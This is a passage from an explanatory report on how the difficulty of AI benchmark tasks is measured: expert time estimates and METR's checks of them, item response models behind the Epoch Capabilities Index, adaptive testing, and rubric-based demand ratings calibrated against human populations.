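SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems from section 1, probably has the best-known expert time estimates in AI evaluation. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three developers labelling each one. They first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Their main job was to find problems with vague descriptions or unfair marking, but they also estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write a solution, choosing from four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours.

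The estimates assume that the engineer can find the solution, but OpenAI expected a typical engineer to fail some of the tasks, so the label "under 15 minutes" doesn't indicate how often engineers would succeed. The time bands do show how difficult the tasks are, which a model's overall score does not. About 90% of the tasks are estimated to take under an hour, and Epoch AI concluded from this that the benchmark tests whether AI can make simple edits to code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* later explained that scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark models had seen in training. This doesn't make the estimates less accurate for people, but it does make them less useful for predicting which tasks a model will fail.

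FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, has difficulty tiers that run from undergraduate to research level. Mathematicians rated each problem on the background knowledge it needs, the hours an expert would take to find the key idea, and the hours needed to work out the answer from there. Separating the two time estimates partly answers the objection that long tasks aren't always hard. A problem that takes ten hours of thought and one of calculation has the same total time as one that takes an hour of thought and ten of calculation, but the separate ratings distinguish them.

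MirrorCode's estimates are the least precise of the three. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours at a cost of $251, and its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the human work involved ranges from two weeks to four months. The top of that range is 8.5 times the bottom, or about 3.1 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that is 11 months of AI progress.

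Other evaluators combine estimates with measurements. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its main set of cybersecurity problems and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that the estimates could be too high or too low and calls human baselines a more objective measure of difficulty.

### Estimates against measured times

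Few researchers have timed people on tasks that experts had already rated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the time-horizon paper, reports that METR did so on a small scale for SWE-bench Verified. METR's contractors made seven attempts at six of the tasks. The four tasks rated "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one rating was right. Both tasks rated "one to four hours" took between two and three hours.

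| Developers' estimate | Tasks in the benchmark | Value METR assigned | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (4 tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 30 minutes | not measured |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes (2 tasks) |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 480 minutes | not measured |

The measured average in the easiest band is more than eight times the assigned value. Part of that gap arises because METR represented each band by the geometric mean of its two ends, which is 3.9 minutes if the band starts at one minute. On average, people took a little over twice as long as 15 minutes, the top of the range the developers had estimated.

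The developers may also have been right about the engineer they had in mind, who, unlike METR's contractors, had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. On short tasks in METR's own collection, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which an estimator could easily overlook. A fixed delay like this would lengthen a ten-minute job considerably but a three-hour one hardly at all, which would produce the pattern in the table.

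Uneven errors of this kind affect estimates of AI progress. Weaker models succeed mostly on easy tasks, so if the time estimates for those tasks are too short, the models' horizons will be too short as well. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of Claude 3 Opus at 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, a stronger model, the figures were 39 and 51 minutes. The gap between the two models is sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from the same period. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the time estimates may not explain the whole difference, but here the measured speed of progress is as vulnerable to human timing errors as the measured level.

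In a larger study, people forecast their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who listed tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They completed 246 tasks. One developer forecast that it would take an hour without AI to fix a program that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence, but the fix took 24 minutes.

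Forecasts and actual times had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 for jobs done without AI and 0.64 for jobs done with it. A correlation of 0.59 means the forecasts accounted for about 35% of the variation in times, which isn't much for people who knew the code so well. However, Becker and colleagues had asked for jobs of no more than two hours, and a narrow range tends to lower the correlation. Forecasts for jobs ranging from minutes to weeks would probably correlate better with actual times.

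The developers were much worse at judging what AI did to their speed. They expected AI tools to cut their times by 24%, but the tools of early 2025 increased them by 19%. Even after doing the jobs, the developers believed that AI had cut their times by 20%, presumably because nobody had done the same job both with and without AI.

### When a rough rating is enough

People who rely on expert ratings can reply that they need only the order of the tasks, and sometimes only four broad bands. For example, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench but 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. To check whether the score had risen only because hard problems had been removed, OpenAI compared AI systems' results within each time band. Scores had risen within the bands too, most clearly in the two easiest, which supported OpenAI's view that the review had removed impossible problems at every level of difficulty.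 This comparison works even if "under 15 minutes" really means half an hour, as long as the bands mean the same thing in both versions of the benchmark.

METR's small check also supports the reply. Both tasks labelled "one to four hours" took longer than all four labelled "under 15 minutes". But the slowest of those four took more than ten times as long as the fastest, even though they had the same label. Expert ratings seem good enough to separate quick fixes from tasks that take hours, but not to rank a benchmark's individual tasks.

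Experts' ranking of tasks by difficulty can also be wrong. The expert blind spot can reverse it, and a ranking that holds for people may not hold for AI systems. Either problem could explain why GPQA-Diamond's difficulty labels matched AI difficulty so weakly in NIST's study. Such errors matter little when a designer drops the easiest tasks from a benchmark, but more when a company decides which jobs to trust to an AI system.

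The reply fails entirely for claims about amounts of work, such as "AI can do tasks that take people weeks", because a ranking can be correct whether the tasks take days or months. Evaluators can reduce the risk by timing people on a few tasks in each band and correcting the estimates to match. METR needed only seven attempts to discover that SWE-bench Verified's shortest band was unreliable, and Epoch AI could do the same with the smallest programs in MirrorCode. But in SWE-bench Verified the error was large for short tasks and small for longer ones, so a correction based on small programs might be wrong for a project the size of gotree.

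## The case for inferring difficulty from AI results

The tasks that AI systems fail are direct evidence of what is hard for them. Human completion times and expert ratings are only indirect evidence, and GPQA-Diamond's difficulty labels, for example, are weakly related to AI results. AI results are also plentiful, because developers publish benchmark scores for most major new systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* placed 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 existing scores, and the calculation usually took a few seconds. By comparison, METR's 2025 study needed 2,529 hours of human work for 170 tasks.

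A common scale can also compare AI systems across a wider range of ability than a single benchmark can. Benchmarks tend to reach *saturation*, the point at which the best systems solve nearly everything, within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, can't separate o1 from o3 because both would get almost everything right, and FrontierMath can't separate GPT-2 from its predecessor because both would score zero. A scale that covers both benchmarks can compare all four systems.

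### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Suppose three AI systems attempt four items, with the results in the table. The percentages are the chances of success that the Rasch model predicts when fitted to these twelve results.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | solved (90%) | solved (90%) | solved (60%) | failed (60%) | 1.29 |
| System B | solved (71%) | failed (71%) | failed (29%) | solved (29%) | 0 |
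| System C | failed (40%) | solved (40%) | failed (10%) | failed (10%) | −1.29 |
| **Difficulty** | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | |

A computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties from the pattern of successes. It can start with all seven values at 0, which gives every system a 50% chance on each item, or two predicted successes out of four. System A solved three items, so the computer raises its ability, and it lowers System C's. Two of the three systems solved item 1, more than the predicted one and a half, so the computer lowers that item's difficulty. Each change affects other predictions, so the computer keeps adjusting until the predicted number of successes matches the actual number for every system and every item. System A's four percentages then add up to three successes, and item 1's three add up to two, apart from rounding.

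The Rasch model gives items 3 and 4 the same difficulty because one system solved each. But the strongest system solved item 3, whereas item 4 defeated the strongest system and not the middle one. Item 3 looks like the better guide to ability. The *two-parameter model* allows for this by giving each item a second number, its *discrimination* or slope, written $\alpha$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha\,(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$$

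If $\alpha$ is 1 for every item, this is the Rasch model. A system one unit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of solving it when $\alpha$ is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 88% when it is 2. For a system one unit below, the chances are 38%, 27% and 12%. An item with a steep slope therefore separates systems just above its difficulty from those just below it, but gives little information about systems further away.

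A drawback of giving each item a slope is that difficulty no longer ranks items in the same order for every system. Suppose one item has difficulty 0 and slope 2, and another has difficulty 0.5 and slope 0.5. A system of ability 1 has an 88% chance of solving the first and a 56% chance of solving the second. For a system of ability −1, the chances are 12% and 32%, so the item with the lower difficulty is harder for that system. The number of correct answers is also no longer enough to determine a system's ability, because it matters which items the system solved.

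Twelve results are far too few to estimate slopes. Item 3 perfectly separates System A from the other two, so the fit would keep improving as the item's slope grew without limit. Evaluators deal with this by using many more systems and often adding a *prior*, a starting assumption that makes extreme values unlikely unless the data strongly support them.

### A scale with no natural zero or unit

As section 1 noted, adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no Rasch prediction. In the table, System A would move to 11.29 and item 4 to 10.87, but the gap would still be 0.42 and the predicted chance 60%. No amount of data can therefore determine the scale's zero point. The two-parameter model also has no natural unit, because multiplying every ability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 leaves its predictions unchanged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets both the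 zero point and the unit by convention, giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Two tests that different systems took will therefore have unrelated scales until something links them. Shared items can do it. Suppose three items appear in an old test and a new one. Their difficulties are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.3 on the old scale and −1.0, −0.6 and 0.4 on the new. The differences are 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, so adding 2.0 to every value on the new scale converts it to the old one, and a system with a new-scale ability of 0.7 gets 2.7. (If the units differ too, the conversion also needs a multiplier.)

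The evaluator can also check the shared items for unusual shifts. If the third item had come out at −1.7 on the new scale, its difference would have been 4.0, about twice that of the others. In that case, the newer systems might have seen the item in training, and the evaluator should probably drop it from the link. Jiang and colleagues note that educational testers routinely watch for such shifts in reused items, partly because they can reveal leaks.

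Benchmarks that share no items can still be placed on a common scale through the AI systems that have taken them. If one system has taken WinoGrande and MMLU, another MMLU and GPQA, and a third GPQA and FrontierMath, their results link WinoGrande to FrontierMath even though no system took both. The link is only as reliable as these overlaps, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out systems with three or fewer benchmark scores. Anthropic has an internal version of the scale that covers about 300 systems and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page of notes on the institute, too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones for the two sets of scores to be directly comparable.

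### The same mathematics for people and machines

These formulas can be applied to results from any kind of test-taker. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) used them to give a numerical difficulty to every problem in six collections. Three of the collections are problems from American school mathematics competitions, programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, and chess puzzles from Lichess, and their difficulties come from human results. The other three are arithmetic word problems, school science questions and WinoGrande. Their difficulties come from the answers of thousands of language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

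For the mathematics competitions, Ding and colleagues started from the percentage of students who solved each problem. People use Codeforces and Lichess for years and improve, so assigning each person a single ability would be wrong. For these sites, the researchers used Glicko-2, a rating system developed for chess that lets ratings change over time. Each attempt counts as a match between a person and a problem. A problem gains rating points when someone fails it, and gains more if that person is highly rated. For the item response models, Ding and colleagues tried versions with one to four parameters. The best were the one-parameter model and a variant that allows for lucky guesses, so adding slopes, as the two-parameter model does, doesn't always help.

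The half of Easy2Hard-Bench rated from human results cost little to produce because the contests had already taken place. Few of the long tasks that evaluators now care about have existing records of human performance. The two halves are also on separate scales, because each collection is rated from either human or language model results. A chess puzzle rated from human games and a science question rated from language models have no shared items or test-takers to link their ratings.

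### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale built from AI results is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI developed from the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The ECI uses the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of an item and the expected score in place of the chance of success. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes systems as more capable if they score well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks as more difficult if capable systems score badly on them. These definitions depend on each other, as in the small table above, so the computer fits all the values at once.

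Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A system that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. This means ARC-AGI separates systems near its difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

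Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November 2026, above the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI had just switched to a Bayesian calculation, which produces a probability distribution for each system's score instead of a single best value. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty as a reason for the change. The new method also estimates the probability that one system is more capable than another, which was 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI now lists an "OpenAI ECI" among the measures in *Research acceleration* (2026).

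The scale has some independent support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates capability without using release dates, yet its estimates for the best systems rose steadily over time, by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. These estimates also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. On systems left out of the fitting, they accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, against a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare.

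What the index gives up is a human unit. Epoch AI itself calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves", and a score of 174 would be a different number if Epoch AI had picked other reference systems. A reader who wants to know what a five-point lead means has to borrow from a scale with human data behind it. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a conversion formula for its own units:

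$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69 \times \text{capability} - 4.58}$$

GPT-5's capability of 2.65 converts to about three hours, which is a third longer than the 2 hours and 17 minutes METR measured. The conversion is useful, but it can't replace METR's human times because it was fitted to them.

A top score can reveal little about whether an AI system meets human standards, as Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work show. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged AI systems on tasks the institute does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, scoring 65% on average. In a follow-up report that covered the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong (2026) found that none of six systems, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Hong and colleagues attribute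 part of the gap between benchmark scores and real work to designers often calibrating benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead of people.

### Where the estimates break down

AI difficulty depends on which systems took the test. In the small table, items 1 and 3 differ by 1.75 logits. Without System B, their estimates would be equal, because System A solved both items and System C failed both. One missing system matters much less among hundreds. Under the Rasch model, item difficulties don't depend on the sample, but only if the model fits. New generations of AI systems can break that condition, because a new training method may make one kind of item easy and leave another as hard as before.

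The estimates also go out of date. Epoch AI recalculates everything when new results come in, so a system's score can change without anyone retesting it. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in an earlier analysis by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 in November. New results, the new method or both could explain the rise. Developers may also train systems to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Recalculation works well for a leaderboard, and defenders of the approach can reply that most users want to compare current systems with each other. But a safety rule that refers to a fixed level of difficulty needs that level to mean the same thing in two years.

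Statistical formulas usually treat test-takers as independent, but AI systems are not. Companies release several versions of one model, and many of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were modified copies of a few originals. Suppose 100 systems belong to five families of 20, and results on an item have a correlation of 0.5 within each family. By the standard formula from survey statistics, the 100 systems give about as much information on that item's difficulty as 10 independent ones. An analysis that ignored the correlation would report an uncertainty about a third as large as it should be. A large family can also skew the difficulty scale, making an item look hard because one base model handles it badly.

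Items that every system fails have no finite difficulty estimate, because raising the estimate always improves the fit a little. Items that every system solves have the opposite problem. A prior makes an estimate possible but then largely determines it. Even a few successes don't help much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, since most of their scores lie near zero, where the curve is almost flat. The hardest tasks are often the ones that matter most to people worried about dangerous capabilities, and AI results can establish little more about these tasks than that no system has succeeded yet.

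The same flatness affects estimates for the best systems. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the index, estimates ECI from a single score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% gives an ECI of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75, and a score of 95% gives 176 with an uncertainty of 4. The slope of the logistic curve is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the curve is about five times flatter at 95% and the uncertainty is correspondingly larger.

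Epoch AI's new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. The log-odds of 99.9% are 6.9, while those of 99% are 4.6. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a perfect score changed to 99.9% would place a system 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 46 points if it were changed to 99%. Other benchmarks will pull the estimate back, but Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit still affects the index. Epoch AI reduces this effect by including only systems with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

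A single score may also hide differences between domains. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable in software engineering by 164 to 167. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar pattern by comparing real scores with predicted ones. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. To address this, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general one. The software engineering index is the better guide for choosing a coding assistant, and the general index is best kept for broad trends.

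A difficulty scale inferred from AI results does not show where "human level" falls. People could take some of the benchmarks and be added as extra test-takers, but their position on the scale would depend heavily on which benchmarks they took. People would have ranked below the AI systems of early 2025 on GPQA, where leading systems had already passed specialists, and far above them on the second edition of ARC-AGI. Human results can link the AI scale to a human one only if people and AI systems find roughly the same items hard.

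### Shorter tests and fuller records

Once evaluators know how difficult the questions are, they can measure a new system with far fewer of them. *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes how to do this with *adaptive testing*. The evaluator gives the system the most informative question for its estimated ability, records the answer, updates the estimate and repeats until the estimate is precise enough. Under the Rasch model, the information from one question is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the system's chance of answering correctly. This peaks at 0.25 when the chance is 50% and is only about 0.01 when the chance is 99%, so it takes about 25 questions at 99% to learn as much as from one at 50%.

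In the chapter's example of a stopping rule, the test ends once the standard error is 0.3 logits or less. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information, so the test needs total information of about 11.1. Reaching that takes 45 perfectly matched items, or 124 items that the system has a 90% chance of solving. Stanford AIMS Lab cites a study in which 50 adaptively chosen questions per benchmark supported decisions about as accurate as those from the full evaluation, with 99.9% fewer queries.

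Adaptive testing makes AI results even cheaper by skipping items that are far too easy or too hard for the system being tested. But it doesn't fix a bad scale, because if every item is too easy, it can only pick the least easy ones. It also requires first running a pilot group of systems on every item. If the new system differs from that group, for example because it was trained in a new way, the test will choose the wrong items and give inaccurate scores.

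Better records would help more with the weaknesses of AI-based difficulty. Most developers publish one score per benchmark, and ECI is calculated from these scores, so it can't show whether a system gained ten points because it was more capable or because questions had leaked into its training data. Jiang and colleagues argue that a science of AI evaluation requires *item-level* results: the test conditions, the content of each item, and each system's response and its score. They have started a public repository, OpenEval, to collect these results.

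With item-level results, other researchers can recalculate difficulties for the systems they care about, see whether related systems fail the same items, and drop items that no longer distinguish between systems. They can also look for items whose results conflict with those on the rest of the test, since these may have a wrong answer key. Without such checks, bad tests can stay in use for a long time. Jiang and colleagues give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text, which by 2023 could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT but was still widely used in safety research after 2024.

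Publishing every question makes it easier for future systems to train on the answers, which would ruin the items the data were meant to protect. A benchmark's owner can avoid most of that by keeping the questions private and releasing a table showing which systems solved which numbered items. The table is enough to estimate difficulties and slopes and to flag suspicious items, such as item 4 in the small example, which the strongest system failed and a weaker one solved. Someone would still have to read the item to find out whether its answer key is wrong or it calls for a different skill.

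## The case for describing what a task demands

Evaluators who use the fourth anchor, task demands, first read the item and describe what it requires, such as specialist knowledge or a long chain of steps. Nobody has to attempt the item, so its rating stays the same when AI systems improve or a different group of people takes the test.

A description of a task's demands can also explain why a system fails, which a success rate can't. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. The same comparison works for a task that no person or machine has tried.

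### Counting steps

Some descriptions are formal measures that follow from the task's definition, such as the size of a puzzle, the number of steps in its shortest solution, and the number of positions a solver might have to search.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of $n$ discs on one of them, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other $n-1$ must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move on top of it. If $T(n)$ is the number of moves in the shortest solution, then

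$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1, \quad T(1) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad T(n) = 2^n - 1$$

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three discs, 1,023 with ten and more than a million with twenty. An evaluator can therefore create items of almost any length and know exactly how many moves each requires, without collecting data from people or AI systems.

The length of a solution can mislead, because a long solution can follow from a short rule. In the Tower of Hanoi, the rule is to move the smaller discs out of the way, move the largest, and put the smaller ones back on top. Someone who understands this for three discs needs no new idea for twenty. Suppose an AI system knows the rule, gets each move right 99.9% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A chart of these results would look like a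 collapse in reasoning, although every failure came from a mistake in applying the rule. If the evaluator asked instead for a program that prints the moves, the same few lines of code would work for any number of discs.

The ten-disc Tower of Hanoi is harder than the 15-puzzle when difficulty is measured by solution length, but easier when it is measured by the number of positions. The ten discs can be arranged in 59,049 ways. The 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4×4 frame, has about ten trillion reachable positions, though none is more than 80 moves from the solution.

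The length of the shortest rule that generates the solution might be a better measure, but no program can compute it for every problem, and a short rule may still be very hard to discover. Ballon and colleagues note that formal measures tend to be either incomputable or very narrow, like the number of counterexamples needed to disprove a theorem. Most benchmark items, such as questions about contract law, have no formula for difficulty.

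### Rating what each task requires

Zhou and colleagues use written rubrics instead of formulas. Their 18 scales include 11 for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five for knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two are *atypicality*, how unlikely the task is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and *volume*, which reflects how long the task takes to read and complete. They use volume to address the Tower of Hanoi problem. A question with ten simple sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it requires no more mathematical ability, so only its volume rating should be higher. They record separately how hard the answer is to guess.

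Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", and each level has a description and three example tasks. On the attention scale, finding the only blue car in a car park full of red ones is level 1, and tracking two players through an entire professional basketball game is 5+. To make the levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that about one person in a hundred could solve a task at level 3, one in a thousand at level 4 and one in ten thousand at level 5.

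GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 900, with three people rating each question. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 usually counts as good. After they settled their differences, GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. Raters from outside the team might agree less, since even the authors attributed some of their disagreements to misread terms and gaps in their knowledge.

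To measure an AI system's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each level, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. The ability is the level at which a curve fitted to these rates crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower the percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3. Results from other AI systems wouldn't change the ability either, whereas they can change a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

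The ratings also show what a benchmark tests. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score could have several causes.

### Predicting results on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions each of 15 language models would answer correctly. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the 18 ratings and the guessing measure. They compared these forests with two predictors that used the question's text: a language model trained for the purpose, and a simpler method based on numerical representations of the words.

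The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model solved than to one the model failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
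| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they predicted better on unfamiliar ones, where evaluators most need predictions. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training a predictor on them took four seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the language model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

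However, an AUROC of 0.75 still means that one pair in four is ranked in the wrong order. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the advantage on new benchmarks was only 0.71 against 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. Because o1 answered 84% of the whole collection correctly, there were few failures to learn from, and current systems would leave even fewer. The researchers propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ tasks into levels from 5 to 10+. Meanwhile, *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to make testing cheaper by picking small subsets of benchmarks.

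### Tying the levels to the world's population

The rule that each level is ten times rarer than the last was only a rule of thumb. In February 2026 Romero and colleagues tried to replace it with figures based on human results. They collected questions with published success rates from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds (64 questions)
- TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for younger pupils (300)
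- ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests (25)
- UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older adults (13)
- ReliabilityBench, an AI benchmark that 189 people in Britain and the United States also took (401)

The researchers used five language models to extend these results to the world's population. Each prompt described the test and the people who took it, and gave the question, the correct answer and the success rate. In one PISA question, for example, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The model then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person alive in 2025 would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and other factors. The researchers worded each prompt in 27 ways to check that the phrasing didn't determine the answer.

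They converted the estimates into levels with the formula

$$\text{level} = -\log_B(p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would succeed and $B$ is the factor by which that share shrinks from one level to the next. For each scale, they used the questions on which that demand was highest and fitted a line through the average estimated difficulty at each rubric level. The slope of the line gives $B$. If the rule of thumb were right, $B$ would be 10 on every scale, and going up four levels would make success 10,000 times rarer.

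| Scale | Estimated $B$ | How much rarer success becomes over four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | about 87,000 times |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | about 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 670 times |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | about 9 times |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | about 7 times |
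| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2.5 times |

If these figures are roughly right, level 4 for comprehension is far less rare than level 4 for attention, and a chart that compares an AI system's abilities side by side will mislead readers. Romero and colleagues consider the knowledge scale well calibrated, but over four levels its $B$ of 5.1 differs from the rule of thumb by a factor of 15. They also report that, after recalibration, current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

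The table's reliability depends on the accuracy of the language models' estimates. To test them, the researchers gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which was known. On ICAR, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when simply assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup.

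On TIMSS, the estimates were mostly no more accurate than the unadjusted country rates. Their errors averaged 12 to 16 points, against 13 for the unadjusted rates, and they correlated with the true rates at 0.53 to 0.71, against 0.83. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of mostly Western countries that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland and Egypt. Romero and colleagues see this difference as a predictable effect of cultural distance. That may be so, but most of the world's people live outside the countries where the method worked, which is a serious weakness in a scale meant for the whole world.

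Estimating results for the whole world is also harder than this test. In the test, the subgroup is part of the sample whose results are being predicted, whereas the world's population includes small children and people with dementia, and nobody has given them these questions. On ICAR, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' actual results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. The world's population might well do worse than ICAR's test-takers, most of whom were students, but at least one model's estimate of the gap must be wrong.

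Each scale's value of $B$ also rests on at most five averages. On the scale for understanding other minds, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, probably because there were too few hard questions. Ordinary tests leave out questions that almost nobody can answer, which may make the top levels look easier than they are. The evidence is good enough to reject using a $B$ of 10 for every scale, but not good enough to rely on the replacement values.

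### How much still depends on people

Demand ratings don't change when new test-takers arrive, but they still depend on people. People wrote the rubrics, chose the examples and checked GPT-4o's work. The levels refer to the share of people who could succeed. The volume scale is defined as proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, which is very close to METR's measure of difficulty.

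Using people to set the units does little harm. Romero and colleagues compare it to basing a unit of length on the average human foot, which could then be used to measure anything. The choice of demands matters more, because any list of them is a theory of what makes tasks hard. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the approach assumes that all cognitive tasks have something in common and that a moderate number of basic capabilities, found in people, animals and machines, can account for them. If an AI system fails for a reason that isn't on the list, such as the way it splits words into pieces, the ratings won't account for it.

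Zhou and colleagues accept that the levels can't be checked against true values, and cite the predictions as evidence that the levels are useful. This is a reasonable test, but it doesn't show that their list of 18 scales is better than others. They found that just six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set, so other lists might do equally well. The predictions are therefore better evidence for describing demands in general than for any particular explanation of a failure. To show that a system failed because its logical reasoning was too weak, an evaluator would need to change the demand for logical reasoning, keep the other demands fixed, and see whether the result changed.

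### Problems nobody has solved

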